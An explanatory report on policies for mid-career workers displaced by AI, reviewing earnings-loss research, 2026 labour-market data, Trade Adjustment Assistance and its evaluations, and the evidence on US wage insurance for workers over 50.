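# Policies for helping mid-career workers through AI-driven job transitions

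## Losing a job in mid-career: what it costs and what policy can change

A displaced worker is someone who loses a steady job because the work has gone, for example when a plant closes or an employer abolishes the position. Governments have long run programmes for displaced workers, mostly with foreign competition or recessions in mind, and the spread of AI into office work has revived the debate over which programmes are worth having. Some proposals would top up the pay of people who have to take lower-paid jobs. Others would subsidise retraining, fund more jobs in care, or reward firms that train their staff and buy tools that make those staff more productive. The focus here is on mid-career workers, roughly those aged 35 to 60 with years of experience in one occupation, though programmes set different age limits.

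Displacement is common even when the economy is doing well. Between January 2023 and December 2025, 3.3 million people in the United States lost jobs they had held for at least three years, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026). That was 746,000 more than in the previous survey. By January 2026, about 73% of those aged 25 to 54 were working again, but only 57% of those aged 55 to 64. Of the people who had lost one full-time job and found another, about 49% earned at least as much as before, down from 62% two years earlier.

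### Why the loss outlasts the unemployment

Unemployment insurance pays workers only while they are out of work, but most of what an experienced worker loses comes after starting a new job. In California, the benefit replaces up to half of previous weekly earnings, capped at $450 a week, for up to 26 weeks (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026, *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*). That comes to $11,700 at most.

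*Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) provides the standard estimates, based on Social Security earnings records from 1974 to 2008. It compares the earnings of displaced men with those of similar men who kept their jobs. The displaced men were aged 50 or younger, had spent at least three years with an employer of 50 or more people, and left when that employer was shedding at least 30% of its workforce. In the first year they earned 25% less than before if they lost the job in an expansion, and 39% less if they lost it in a recession. Ten to twenty years later the shortfall was still about 10% for the first group and 15 to 20% for the second.

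Most of this earnings loss must come from lower wages or shorter hours rather than long unemployment among a few workers, because most people who lose a job return to work and the median worker lost about as much as the average one. *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses* (Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury, 2018) separated the effects of wages and hours in Washington State after the 2008 recession. It found that the loss came mainly from hourly wages, which fell at displacement and recovered slowly.

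The reason wages drop is less settled. Some of an experienced worker's knowledge is useful to only one employer (its systems, its customers, whom to ask), and this firm-specific skill loses its value when the job ends. Occupational skill keeps its value at other employers, but not in a different line of work. Losses tend to rise with the time a worker has spent in the job, industry or occupation, as one would expect if skill were the cause. Another possibility is that the old employer paid above the going rate, but Lachowska and her co-authors attribute only 17% of the loss to that. *Why Do Earnings Fall with Job Displacement?*, by Carrington and Fallick, begins from von Wachter's 2010 testimony to Congress, which attributed most long-term losses to skills losing value as industries decline, the end of long-term career jobs, or wages that adjust slowly. The mix of causes matters for policy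 because a course can replace an outdated skill but can't restore lost seniority.

Older workers gain less from retraining because they have fewer working years left. Suppose a course costs a worker $20,000 in fees and forgone pay and raises later earnings by $2,500 a year until 65. With future money discounted at 5% a year, the raise is worth about $41,000 to a 30-year-old, $26,000 to a 50-year-old, and $14,500 to a 58-year-old, who would lose money by taking the course.

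Davis and von Wachter use the same discounting to express years of lower pay as a single total. They divide the loss in year *s* after displacement by 1.05 to the power *s* − 1, so that a dollar lost in the tenth year counts as about 64 cents, and add up the years. For men aged 41 to 50, the total over 15 years averaged $98,519 in 2000 dollars, or 1.8 years of their former pay of about $55,000. Had they kept their jobs, their earnings over those 15 years would have been worth roughly $620,000 each on the same basis, so displacement reduced them by nearly a sixth, equivalent to a pay cut of $9,000 a year. Men aged 31 to 40 lost 1.2 years' pay. Men aged 51 to 60 also lost 1.8 years' pay, but over ten years, which was 24% of what they would otherwise have earned in that time.

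The comparison allows for fixed differences between workers, in case firms let their weaker workers go first and these men would have fallen behind anyway. Von Wachter and two co-authors also found much the same losses when they compared everyone at the shrinking firms, dismissed or not, with everyone at stable ones. Adding people who left their jobs for other reasons to the comparison group cuts the estimate by about a quarter, so the size of the loss is uncertain, though there is still a loss.

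The state of the labour market matters more. Men who lost their jobs when national unemployment was below 5% lost about 1.1 years of pay, compared with 2.8 years when it was 8% or above. Davis and von Wachter also review a study of Pennsylvania in the early 1980s, a very bad case, where death rates among mature men who had lost stable jobs rose by up to 100% in the near term.

Losses from AI could be smaller or larger than these estimates suggest. The men in the main estimates left shrinking firms between 1980 and 2005. A company that replaces its claims department with software may be growing, and people who left jobs outside mass layoffs lost less on average (though that group includes people who quit). But a machinist whose plant closed could often look for work at another plant. If AI lowers the value of a skill at every employer at once, workers' occupational experience would lose value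 along with their firm-specific experience, and the older figures could be too low.

### AI and jobs by late 2026

AI exposure means the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Some researchers score it by judging whether a language model could halve the time a task takes, while others count how often people use a model for the task. Customer service representatives and software developers score high, while truck drivers and nursing assistants score low. An occupation with a high score won't necessarily lose jobs, because a tool that speeds up the work can also make workers more valuable.

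*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the newest figures by age, using records from the payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. It finds no economy-wide displacement, but it does find a gap among young workers. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. This happened because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more of them. Over the same period, employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the exposed occupations rose by about 10%.

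Brynjolfsson and his co-authors describe this pattern without claiming to prove that AI caused it. The gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9 once they allow for the share of graduates in each occupation, and some of the divergence predates ChatGPT. The data are also limited for studying mid-career workers because the panel contains only firms that stayed in it throughout. It therefore misses people whose employer closed, and closures or moves account for about a third of long-tenured displacement in the official survey. Headcounts also don't show whether a 45-year-old kept her job or lost it to another 45-year-old.

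Unemployment data show no broad jump among exposed workers either. According to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, unemployment has risen 0.77 percentage points since 2022 among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth. In California, Hyman and colleagues found no statewide surge in benefit claims from exposed occupations up to May 2026, but claims rose and stayed high among exposed college graduates and in the San Francisco Bay Area. The Next Web (2026), a technology news site, reported no outsized jump in any age group. The October update of the California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026) put claims from highly exposed jobs at about 49,800 a month, down slightly.

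Two findings from 2026 suggest the opposite for older workers. Goldman Sachs economists concluded that workers aged 35 and over were hurt most by AI layoffs and that their job searches took about five weeks longer (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*). Researchers at Boston College found that AI-exposed workers over 55 were leaving their jobs more often than before ChatGPT (Diamant, 2026, *AI may be nudging some older workers into early retirement, study finds*). People who retire early don't count as unemployed, so a stable unemployment rate is not evidence against such departures.

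These results are compatible because most experienced workers are keeping their jobs, while the minority who lose them are searching in a market where firms hire very little. *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026) reports that US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, while payrolls shrank by 6,000. Unemployment fell partly because the labour force lost a million people over the year, a figure from *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026). Even so, long-term unemployment was rising in August, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Hiring rebounded in August, but long-term unemployment continued to rise* (2026).

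The case for a mid-career policy rests on how much each displaced worker loses, and on the risk that many will be displaced at once in a downturn, when those losses are largest. It can't yet rest on the number of workers affected. By that measure, young people who never get hired have the stronger claim, and a payment based on a previous wage does nothing for them. A programme set up now would mostly serve people who lost their jobs for other reasons, unless officials could pick out the layoffs caused by AI, and exposure scores don't identify the cause of any particular layoff. The workers affected by AI may also differ from those such programmes usually serve. *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, finds that the most exposed workers tend to be older, more educated and better paid. A programme with a low earnings ceiling would therefore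 miss many of them.

### Four levers

The most direct response is wage insurance, which pays a displaced worker part of the gap between the old wage and a lower new one for a limited time. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) examines the American scheme for people over 50 who lost work to foreign trade. The scheme paid up to half the gap for up to two years, so a worker who went from $48,000 to $40,000 could draw $4,000 a year. Unlike unemployment insurance, it paid only once the person had a new job, and eligible workers did return to work sooner. But the payments covered at most two years of a loss that lasts fifteen, and a subsidy for low pay might lead people to take poor jobs.

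Governments can instead pay for retraining. When an occupation is in decline, retraining addresses the underlying problem, which a cash payment does not. But workers need savings to live on during the course and have to predict who will be hiring when it ends, and returns are weaker for older people. Predicting demand gets harder when the exposed occupations change with each new AI model. Sector-based training tries to reduce this uncertainty by involving employers from one industry in designing the course. The provider also screens applicants and helps them find a job.

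Retraining is little use without vacancies, which is the reason to create demand for other work. The usual candidate is care work, from home care to nursing. Health care added 17,000 jobs in the same November that total employment fell. In a June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed that if unemployment reached about 10%, displaced workers who had used up their benefits should get larger payments for moving into jobs with worker shortages, including child and elder care. The difficulty is whether a laid-off office manager of 52 would want such a job, and at what wage.

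These measures all start after a layoff. Tax breaks, grants and public purchasing could work earlier, by changing what firms build and buy. The aim is to encourage labour-augmenting tools, which make workers more productive or able to do new tasks, rather than tools that do the tasks for them. The payroll data provide some support for this approach. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the employment declines were concentrated in occupations whose workers mainly hand tasks over to AI. Where people mostly use AI as an aid, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. This is a correlation, and it doesn't show whether a tax credit could move a firm from one kind of use to the other. Anthropic, which sells AI and so has a stake in the answer, favours credits for firms that keep and redeploy staff, but concedes that these can prop up unproductive companies.

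### How to read an evaluation

Measuring a programme's effect requires an estimate of how its participants would have fared without it. Evaluations differ mainly in where that estimate comes from.

In a randomised trial, Canada offered two years of wage insurance to randomly selected displaced workers in five cities. The measured effects were modest, but the sample was small and few people used the offer, partly because they had to find full-time work within 26 weeks. A randomised trial can isolate the effect of a programme as it was run, including the effect of restrictive rules like this one.

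Without a lottery, researchers often match participants with outsiders of similar age, past pay and industry. The comparison is unreliable when the groups differ in something nobody recorded, such as determination to find work. An earlier evaluation of American wage insurance had a more basic problem, because it defined participants partly by whether they had found a job. Its own authors doubted the comparison.

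Regression discontinuity compares people just above and just below an eligibility line. Workers in the United States became eligible for wage insurance at 50. Those laid off shortly before and shortly after that birthday differ little, so a jump in later earnings at the line should be due to the programme. Hyman and colleagues applied this method to 76,500 workers at about 1,000 firms. Disability insurance rules also loosen at 50, which could distort the comparison. To correct for this, the researchers used workers who had been refused trade assistance and so faced only the disability change. Even if the result is sound, it applies to people of about 50 and may not hold at 38.

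Their estimates are intention-to-treat effects, meaning the average effect of being offered a programme, whether or not the person used it. They look small when few people take part. If an offer raises average earnings by $500 and one person in five accepts, the average gain per participant is $2,500, provided the offer had no effect on the other four. This condition doesn't hold for wage insurance, because knowing that the subsidy exists can make someone search harder and find a job that pays too much to qualify for it.

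A programme can pass all these tests and still be poor value because of deadweight or crowding out. Deadweight is public money spent on something that would have happened anyway. If a government pays 1,000 firms $5,000 each to train a worker, and 700 of them would have done so regardless, each additional trained worker costs about $16,700. Crowding out occurs when a programme helps one worker get a job that another would have had. It is harder to see, and an ordinary trial can count it as success because the worker who loses out may well be in the comparison group. Hyman, Kovak and Leive calculate that wage insurance paid for itself, but only by assuming that the programme stays too small to affect the wider labour market, which would not be true of a response to mass displacement by AI.

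## Trade Adjustment Assistance: help tied to the cause of a job loss

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) was the main American programme for people who lost their jobs to foreign competition. It paid for retraining and gave them income support for longer than other unemployed workers received it. Congress created it in 1962 and let it lapse in 2022. Members of Congress, academics and AI companies have since pointed to it as a model for helping workers displaced by AI. Its central rule was that workers qualified only if officials agreed that trade had caused their layoff.

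### From petition to training

The process began with a petition to the Department of Labor on behalf of a group of workers at one firm, filed by the employer, a union, a state employment agency or any three of the workers. An investigator had 40 days to decide whether imports had "contributed importantly" to the layoffs, or whether the firm had moved production abroad. Investigators contacted the company, surveyed its customers and checked figures for the industry, according to *Trade Adjustment Assistance* (2007) by GAO, the audit office of Congress. From 2002, layoffs at an affected firm's suppliers could also qualify.

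A certified petition covered everyone who lost a job at the workplace over roughly three years, starting a year before the petition. The state agency got a list of names from the employer and wrote to each worker. Under the rules of the mid-2000s, TAA added up to 104 weeks of payments to the usual 26 weeks of unemployment benefits and covered up to 130 weeks of training. People aged 50 or over could choose wage insurance instead. To keep the extra payments, a worker had to get a waiver or enrol in a course within 16 weeks of the layoff or 8 weeks of certification, whichever was later. According to *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained* (Hyman, 2018), the median recipient drew about $15,000 a year in extended benefits and $7,500 a year for training. States told GAO that participants most often trained as nurses, medical assistants and truck drivers.

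### How few workers it reached

The 1962 law required workers to show that imports resulting from trade agreements were the major cause of their job loss. None of the first 26 petitions succeeded, and officials approved nobody until November 1969, according to *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Equitable Growth, 2026) by Jacob Leibenluft, a former White House budget official. Congress loosened the requirement in 1974, and the Labor Department certified 1.3 million workers between 1975 and 1981. The Reagan administration then cut the allowances and judged petitions more strictly. The approval rate fell from 81% in 1980 to below 15% in both 1981 and 1982.

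Later Congresses widened the programme again, often in exchange for votes on trade deals. Service workers became eligible in 2009, and certifications reached about 280,000 workers in fiscal 2010. But because TAA depended on trade deals, it could not last once those deals became unpopular. Its last renewal, in 2015, set an end date. Service workers lost eligibility in July 2021, and a year later the department had to stop certifying anyone, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2023). The House twice passed bills containing an extension, but the extension never became law. The programme had 6,886 participants in fiscal 2023, according to the fact sheet *TAA Termination Impacts* (updated 2024).

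Even in its better years, TAA failed to reach most of the workers it was meant to help. Between 2004 and 2006, the department certified about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training. Chinese imports eliminated as many as 2 million US jobs in the early to mid-2000s, according to an estimate by the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson that Leibenluft cites. At 130,000 a year, certifying 2 million people would have taken about 15 years.

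Workers dropped out at every stage, and many never petitioned. The department rejected about a third of the petitions it investigated. In 2006, it made 44% of its rejections because the workers did not produce an "article". Many of these petitions came from computer services, and until that year the department counted software as an article only if it came on a physical medium such as a disc. *The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program* (D'Amico and Schochet, 2012) found that about half of eligible workers took up a major benefit, and only about half of those took the training. The department approved the petition for a closed Owens-Illinois plant in Clarion, but six years later only about 35 workers had gone back to college or finished a vocational course, according to the National Skills Coalition, which campaigns for training.

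### Two evaluations with opposite results

The 2012 evaluation by D'Amico and Schochet, of the research firms SPR and Mathematica, found that TAA left society worse off. They studied workers whose petitions the department approved in the year to October 2006. They matched participants with unemployed people from similar areas who had no access to TAA but resembled them in age, schooling, past pay and years in the job, and followed both groups for about four years. They couldn't assign TAA by lottery because everyone who qualified had a right to it.

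Participants spent an average of 80 weeks in the programme, and in the first two years they earned much less than the people matched with them. In the fourth year they still earned $3,300 less than the full comparison group, though about as much as claimants who had used up their unemployment benefits. D'Amico and Schochet put the net loss at $53,802 per participant. About half of it fell on participants, whose extra benefits didn't make up for their lost earnings, and half on the rest of society. Younger participants had caught up by the middle of the third year, but older ones were still behind in both employment and earnings at the end of the fourth.

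Hyman reached nearly the opposite conclusion with a different comparison. The department assigned petitions to investigators mainly by workload, and some investigators approved far more than others. He measured each investigator's leniency by the share of other petitions they had approved, then compared workers from the same industry whose petitions had gone to stricter or more lenient investigators. Workers couldn't choose their investigator, so the groups should otherwise have been alike.

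Suppose a lenient investigator approves 70 of 100 workers and a strict one approves 40 of 100, and the lenient investigator's 100 workers later earn an average of $1,500 a year more than the strict one's. If the groups differ only in their approval rates, the 30 extra approvals account for the whole gain, so each one raised a worker's earnings by an average of $1,500 ÷ 0.30, or $5,000 a year.

Hyman's data covered about 300,000 workers between 1990 and 2011, mostly from stand-alone manufacturing plants and all earning under $50,000. Approved workers gave up roughly $10,000 in earnings while they trained, but ten years later they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers who weren't approved. About two-thirds of the gain came from spending more time employed, and the rest from higher wages.

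The results probably conflict mainly because the matched groups differed in ways nobody recorded. People with a good job offer have little reason to sign up for two years of training, so TAA participants may have had worse prospects from the start. Such hidden differences can reverse an estimate. In Hyman's data, a conventional comparison of approved and rejected workers suggested that approval lowered earnings by $964 a year, but the leniency method gave a large gain.

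Four years is also a short follow-up when training can take up the first two years. About half of the trainees in the 2012 evaluation finished after the recession had begun, whereas many people in the comparison group had gone back to work before it. D'Amico and Schochet acknowledge both problems and say that a longer follow-up might show a better return.

Hyman's estimate has weaknesses too. It reflects petitions that could have gone either way, rather than the clearest cases of damage from imports. It is also surprisingly large. The $50,000 is an intention-to-treat effect, and he cites an estimate that only 25 to 45% of workers with an approved petition used the programme. If the others gained nothing, users gained at least $110,000 each on average over ten years, though they had earned about $27,000 a year and mostly took courses of two years or less.

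The gains also faded, and by the tenth year approved workers earned no more per year than rejected ones. This happened only in states where training was short, and Hyman suggests that brief vocational courses taught skills for which demand soon disappeared. That is plausible, though states with longer courses may differ in other ways. If AI keeps changing which office skills employers want, the gains from a short course could fade sooner. Hyman estimated the return to society at between 0 and 9.1% a year, depending on how much one assumes taxes harm the economy.

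His method tests more convincingly whether approval raised earnings at all. But his main estimate pools workers aged 22 to 65, so it doesn't overturn the discouraging result for older participants in 2012.

### Could anyone prove that AI caused a layoff?

Trade investigators had fairly concrete evidence, because goods crossed a border and a customer could confirm that it now bought from a foreign supplier. Different investigators still reached different decisions on similar claims, and Hyman's method depends on those differences. When workers appealed a rejection, the department or a court reversed it about a third of the time.

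AI's role in a job loss is harder to prove than trade's. The link is clear when a firm closes its claims department in the week it switches on claims software. It is less clear when a firm cuts 5% of its office staff in a year when it also bought AI tools, lost a big client and paid more interest on its debts. Its managers may not know how many people they would have kept without the tools. An employer could also blame AI to help its former staff qualify, or deny AI's role to avoid bad publicity. And the software may belong to another firm, as when a call centre loses a contract because the client has installed a chatbot.

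Employment statistics don't settle whether AI is causing job losses. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI*, an economist's essay against special programmes, argues that AI probably didn't cause the fall in young workers' employment, because the fall began soon after ChatGPT's release, when firms had hardly worked out how to use AI.

Who would qualify for help after losing a job to AI would depend largely on the legal wording. When the law required trade to be the major cause, nobody qualified for seven years. If the law required only that AI "contributed importantly", almost any office layoff might qualify once most firms use AI.

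Officials could certify whole groups of workers instead of proving the cause of each job loss. The Century Foundation, a think tank, proposed extending TAA to job losses from technology. The Labor Department would keep a list of affected occupations, and applicants would supply information about their own layoffs. In 2007, Congress considered a similar shortcut for trade-related job losses, in which three approved petitions from one industry within 180 days would have led to an investigation of the whole industry.

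A second GAO report, *Trade Adjustment Assistance* (2007), roughly estimated that certifying every industry that met the three-petition rule might have raised the number of eligible workers in 2005 from 118,000 to 233,000. If the rule had also required the import share of an industry's market to grow by 15% in a year, the total would have been about 150,000. The looser rule would help more of the workers harmed by imports, but also some who lost their jobs for other reasons, such as clothing workers whose employer had moved the work elsewhere in the United States. A list based on AI exposure scores would be even looser.

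### Should help depend on the cause?

The original argument for cause-specific aid was fairness. The country as a whole gained from freer trade, and President Kennedy argued that the people it injured shouldn't bear the full cost. This applies only partly to AI, since AI's spread through offices didn't result from a treaty. The size of the loss is a better argument, because it is likely to be greater for workers whose skill has lost value at every employer.

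Aid of this kind may also reduce political resistance. Yotam Margalit's study of the 2004 election, which Leibenluft reviews, found that voters turned against the governing party more sharply over jobs lost to foreign competition than over other job losses, especially where officials had denied more workers assistance. D'Amico and Schochet left political effects out of their $53,802 estimate, but they calculated that TAA would have been worth its cost if it had made free trade even slightly easier to enact.

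Restricting aid also saves money. In fiscal 2006, TAA provided about $966 million in benefits and the department certified 123,000 workers, an average of nearly $8,000 per certified worker. Spending that much on each of the 1.1 million long-tenured Americans who now lose their jobs in a typical year would cost about $8.6 billion in 2006 dollars.

Leibenluft nevertheless wants most of the help to go to all displaced workers, with a supplement for those who face particular harm from AI. He thinks it perverse to give a well-paid professional much more help than a low-paid worker just because AI caused the professional's layoff. He also argues that TAA's designers and administrators tried so hard to exclude ineligible workers that they failed to enroll the people the program was meant to help. Even successful applicants often waited months or years for services. To avoid these problems in the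 supplement, he proposes presumptive eligibility, under which people in listed high-risk occupations or industries would qualify automatically when they lost their jobs, with little paperwork.

The Argument rejects "Trade Adjustment Assistance for coders" and calls for stronger unemployment insurance instead, on the grounds that nobody can predict who will need help. A decade ago the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would replace them. Radiology jobs are now more popular than ever, so a subsidy for radiologists would have been wasted.

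These are good reasons not to make each worker prove the cause of their job loss. But stronger unemployment insurance would still leave most of a mid-career worker's loss uncovered. Leibenluft's supplement would need a list of occupations, and the list would contain mistakes. A worker wrongly left off it would miss only the supplement, whereas a worker rejected by TAA lost all the extra help. He also suggests using the cause to decide who pays. The Trade Act of 1974 created a trust fund that was supposed to grow with imports, but no administration ever implemented it. A fund for AI could be financed by taxing those who profit most from AI.

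Wider eligibility is worth paying for only if the help works. Solon and Gramm, in *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, argue that past efforts to cushion such transitions did little for the workers and raised costs for everyone else. In their view, a country gains most from new technology when workers move smoothly into new jobs. Muhlhausen (2013), in *Trade Adjustment Assistance*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, had already used the 2012 evaluation to call the programme ineffective and costly. The evaluation supports these critics on one point, since people who took the income support without the training did worse than their matches for all four years.

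Hyman's results count against the broader claim. In counties with high unemployment, approval made workers about 28 percentage points more likely to change industry and 20 points more likely to move to another area, which is the kind of movement Solon and Gramm want. The evidence is therefore stronger against long payments without training than against the training itself.

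## Wage insurance for American workers over 50

Trade Adjustment Assistance also offered wage insurance to people who preferred to go straight back to work. If a worker aged 50 or over took a lower-paid job, the government paid half the difference for up to two years. Congress started the scheme as a pilot in 2002, and a permanent version, Reemployment Trade Adjustment Assistance, followed in 2009. More than 30,000 people received an average of about $5,600 each between 2009 and 2021. The scheme lapsed with the rest of the programme, but workers with a certified petition who lost their jobs by the end of June 2022 may still be able to claim, according to the State of Connecticut.

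### What a worker could receive

The new job had to be full-time, with a different firm, and pay no more than $50,000 a year. Virginia Works' *Quick overview for RTAA final rule* (2024) defines full-time as 32 hours a week, or just over 20 hours for people also in approved full-time training. Payments stopped after two years, or sooner if they reached $10,000 in total or the worker's pay rose above $50,000, according to Pennsylvania Unemployment Compensation's *Reemployment Trade Adjustment Assistance 2015 (RTAA)*.

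A worker who goes from a job paying $45,000 to one paying $37,000 loses $8,000 a year. The scheme pays half of that loss, or $4,000 a year for two years. If the new job pays only $31,000, the loss is $14,000 a year. The scheme then pays $7,000 in the first year but only $3,000 in the second, because total payments reach the $10,000 cap after about 17 months. This worker gets back 36% of the two-year loss instead of half. The cap could affect anyone whose pay fell by more than $10,000 a year, but 85% of recipients never reached it.

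The two years began when the worker started the new job or used up the usual 26 weeks of unemployment benefits, whichever came first. Someone who took a year to find the $37,000 job would have 18 months of payments left, worth $6,000. Workers who drew wage insurance also lost the right to the extended unemployment benefits that came with retraining.

The $50,000 limit excluded many better-paid people. A manager whose pay fell from $90,000 to $55,000 got nothing, despite losing far more than either worker in the examples.

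### How the subsidy changes a job search

Economists describe job seekers as deciding how hard to look and which offers to accept. The lowest pay a person would accept is called the reservation wage. At that wage, the income from starting now equals the expected gain from waiting for a better offer.

Wage insurance changes both decisions by raising the value of low offers. If *w* is the pay on offer, *w₀* the old pay and *φ* the share of the gap that the scheme covers, a worker who accepts a job below the old pay receives:

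*w* + *φ*(*w₀* − *w*)

With *φ* at one half, this is the midpoint between the old pay and the new. Suppose a worker used to earn $45,000, has an offer of $35,000 and expects to find $41,000 by waiting. Without the subsidy, the better job would pay her $6,000 a year more. With it, the two jobs are worth $40,000 and $43,000, so she would gain only $3,000. Waiting also costs her more, because she forgoes the subsidy as well as the wage. Her reservation wage therefore falls, making her more likely to take the first offer. She also has more reason to send out applications, since the subsidy makes any job below her old pay worth more relative to staying on benefits.

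Wage insurance might matter most for older workers. *Targeted wage support for older unemployed workers* (Berg, Homrighausen and Stephan, 2017) suggests that people may judge what they are worth now by their old wage, and so hold out for pay that employers no longer offer.

The same incentives could leave people in poor jobs. A worker who accepts lower pay because of the subsidy is left with that pay when the subsidy ends. The scheme also weakened the incentive to seek higher pay, because state agencies reviewed each recipient's pay every month and adjusted the subsidy. A $1,000 raise could reduce a worker's subsidy by $500.

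But holding out is risky too, because pay offers tend to get worse the longer someone is out of work. In their model of the American scheme, Hyman and colleagues assume that offers fall by about 2.4% every three months. Someone who returns to work sooner avoids part of that fall, which can make up for being less choosy. Theory therefore predicts a faster return to work, but not whether people end up with lower pay.

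### Comparing workers on either side of 50

Hyman and colleagues used Census records from 24 states and the District of Columbia to compare people who lost their jobs just before and just after turning 50. Of the 76,500 workers, 28,000 came from workplaces where officials had approved a petition for trade assistance, and 48,500 from workplaces where officials had refused one. They left out people who turned 50 within about 18 months after losing their jobs, because those people could become eligible for wage insurance partway through their search.

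Disability insurance rules loosen at 50, which draws some people out of work. Comparing approved workers with refused workers, who couldn't get wage insurance, helps correct for this. Two years after the job loss, approved workers just over 50 were 8.8 percentage points more likely to have a job than those just under 50. Among refused workers, those just over 50 were 7.7 points less likely to have one. If disability insurance affected both groups equally, wage insurance must have offset that 7.7-point drop and added the 8.8 points, for a total effect of about 16.5 points.

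Eligibility for wage insurance raised employment by 8 to 17 percentage points during the first two years, compared with workers just too young for the scheme. The effect disappeared by the end of the fourth year. Over the four years, the younger workers earned $68,630, and eligible workers earned $18,260 (27%) more, not counting the subsidy.

The size of the gain depends heavily on the correction. Without it, the gain among approved workers is only about $10,000, judging by a chart in Abigail Hiller's summary of the study (2024) for the National Bureau of Economic Research. Hyman and colleagues checked the correction at age 55, when the disability rules loosen again but wage insurance does not change. Approved workers just over 55 did worse than those just under 55, and the gap was about as large as the one between refused workers just over and just under 50. This makes it more plausible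 that disability insurance affected both groups similarly.

About two-thirds of the extra earnings came from more time in work, because eligible workers found jobs sooner. Their first spell out of work lasted about five quarters instead of six. About 80% of workers found a job within four years with or without wage insurance, so it didn't bring in people who would otherwise have stayed out for good. The rest of the gain came from higher earnings among people in work, mainly in the fourth year, and the study doesn't establish why.

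### Did people end up in worse jobs?

There is little sign that wage insurance led workers to take worse jobs. Eligible workers earned $338 more than ineligible workers in their first full quarter back at work, but the difference is well within the margin of error, which is wide enough to include starting pay about 11% lower. The evidence on employers is more precise. The researchers used each new firm's age, size and industry to predict what it would typically pay, and could rule out a fall of more than about 3% in that predicted pay. They also found no clear difference in how fast workers' pay grew or how many employers they had afterwards.

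Wage insurance didn't make workers more likely to switch industry either. Its supporters had hoped that workers would use the subsidy to enter growing industries and learn on the job. About 63% of the ineligible workers who found jobs had switched industry within three years, and the share was similar among eligible workers. Hyman and colleagues suggest that younger people might respond more, because they have more working years to benefit from new skills. The subsidy got people back to work but didn't move them towards safer jobs, which leaves a significant gap in the evidence for office workers whose occupations are shrinking everywhere because of AI.

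An earlier study of Virginia followed people for longer and found less favourable results. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021) compared 2,030 workers who had lost their jobs at 45 to 49 or at 50 to 54. About 30% of the older group drew wage insurance. The older group was more likely to be working during the first three years, but after that the difference disappeared, and their earnings as a share of their old pay were equal to the younger group's or slightly lower.

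Virginia's results probably understate the benefit of wage insurance, because the study didn't correct for disability insurance and older people tend to earn less after a job loss anyway. But most of the younger group were in training, and trainees earn little while they study. Some of the early advantage of wage insurance may therefore come from comparing people who were working with people who were studying.

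The national study has the same difficulty, since its workers under 50 could also get retraining and extended benefits. Hyman's separate research on the training found that, over ten years, workers lost earnings at first and gained later. A four-year comparison could therefore measure wage insurance when its effect on earnings is strongest and training when its effect is near its weakest. It is unknown whether people who retrained would eventually earn more than those who went straight back to work.

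Hyman and colleagues tried to address part of this with a simulation. When they cut unemployment benefits in their model from ten quarters to the usual two, the effect of wage insurance on time out of work shrank by at most 6.7%. That is reassuring, but they had chosen some of the model's settings to match their original results, so a direct comparison with people on ordinary unemployment benefits would be stronger evidence.

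### Why the scheme may have paid for itself

The government spent money on the subsidy but recovered some of it when people left unemployment benefits sooner and paid tax on their extra earnings. Hyman and colleagues calculated both the spending and the amount recovered per eligible worker, including those who never claimed the subsidy.

A survey found that 53.1% of eligible workers knew about the scheme. Multiplying that share by the average payment of $5,600 gives a cost of about $2,970 per eligible worker. Administration added $149, for a total of roughly $3,120. The researchers estimate savings of $10,818 per eligible worker, slightly more than half from lower unemployment benefits and the rest from taxes. This leaves the government with a net gain of about $7,700 per eligible worker. The calculation leaves out any savings on disability benefits or training, which would increase the gain.

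Few programmes for adults perform as well as wage insurance. Economists often compare policies by dividing their value to recipients by their net cost to the government. Unemployment insurance usually scores between 0.4 and 1, and Trade Adjustment Assistance training scored 2.7 in Hyman's earlier work. Wage insurance has no meaningful score on this scale because its net cost is negative.

The savings would be smaller for workers outside the trade programme. Trade-displaced workers could draw extended benefits, so getting them back to work after five quarters instead of six saved money. An ordinary claimant's benefits would have run out long before then. Even without any benefit savings, tax on $18,260 of extra earnings would cover the cost, bringing in $4,900 at the study's combined income and payroll tax rate of about 27%. With the uncorrected gain of $10,000, however, the tax would bring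 in only $2,700, about $400 less than the cost.

That test is deliberately harsh. Some people would return to work early enough to reduce spending on benefits, and the cost estimate is probably too high because it assumes that everyone who knew about the scheme drew an average payment. If only 30% did, as in Virginia's older group, payments would cost $1,680 per eligible worker. The evidence that wage insurance cost little or nothing is therefore stronger than the evidence that it saved $7,700.

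### Limits of the American evidence

The main estimate comes from workplaces where people were likely to use the scheme. Many eligible workers had never heard of it, so the researchers used the characteristics of past petitions to predict where take-up would be high, and kept about half of the approved petitions. With looser or stricter filters, the earnings gain ranged from about $12,000 to $22,000. Effects were larger where predicted take-up was higher, as one would expect if wage insurance was responsible. This pattern also means that a poorly publicized scheme would achieve less.

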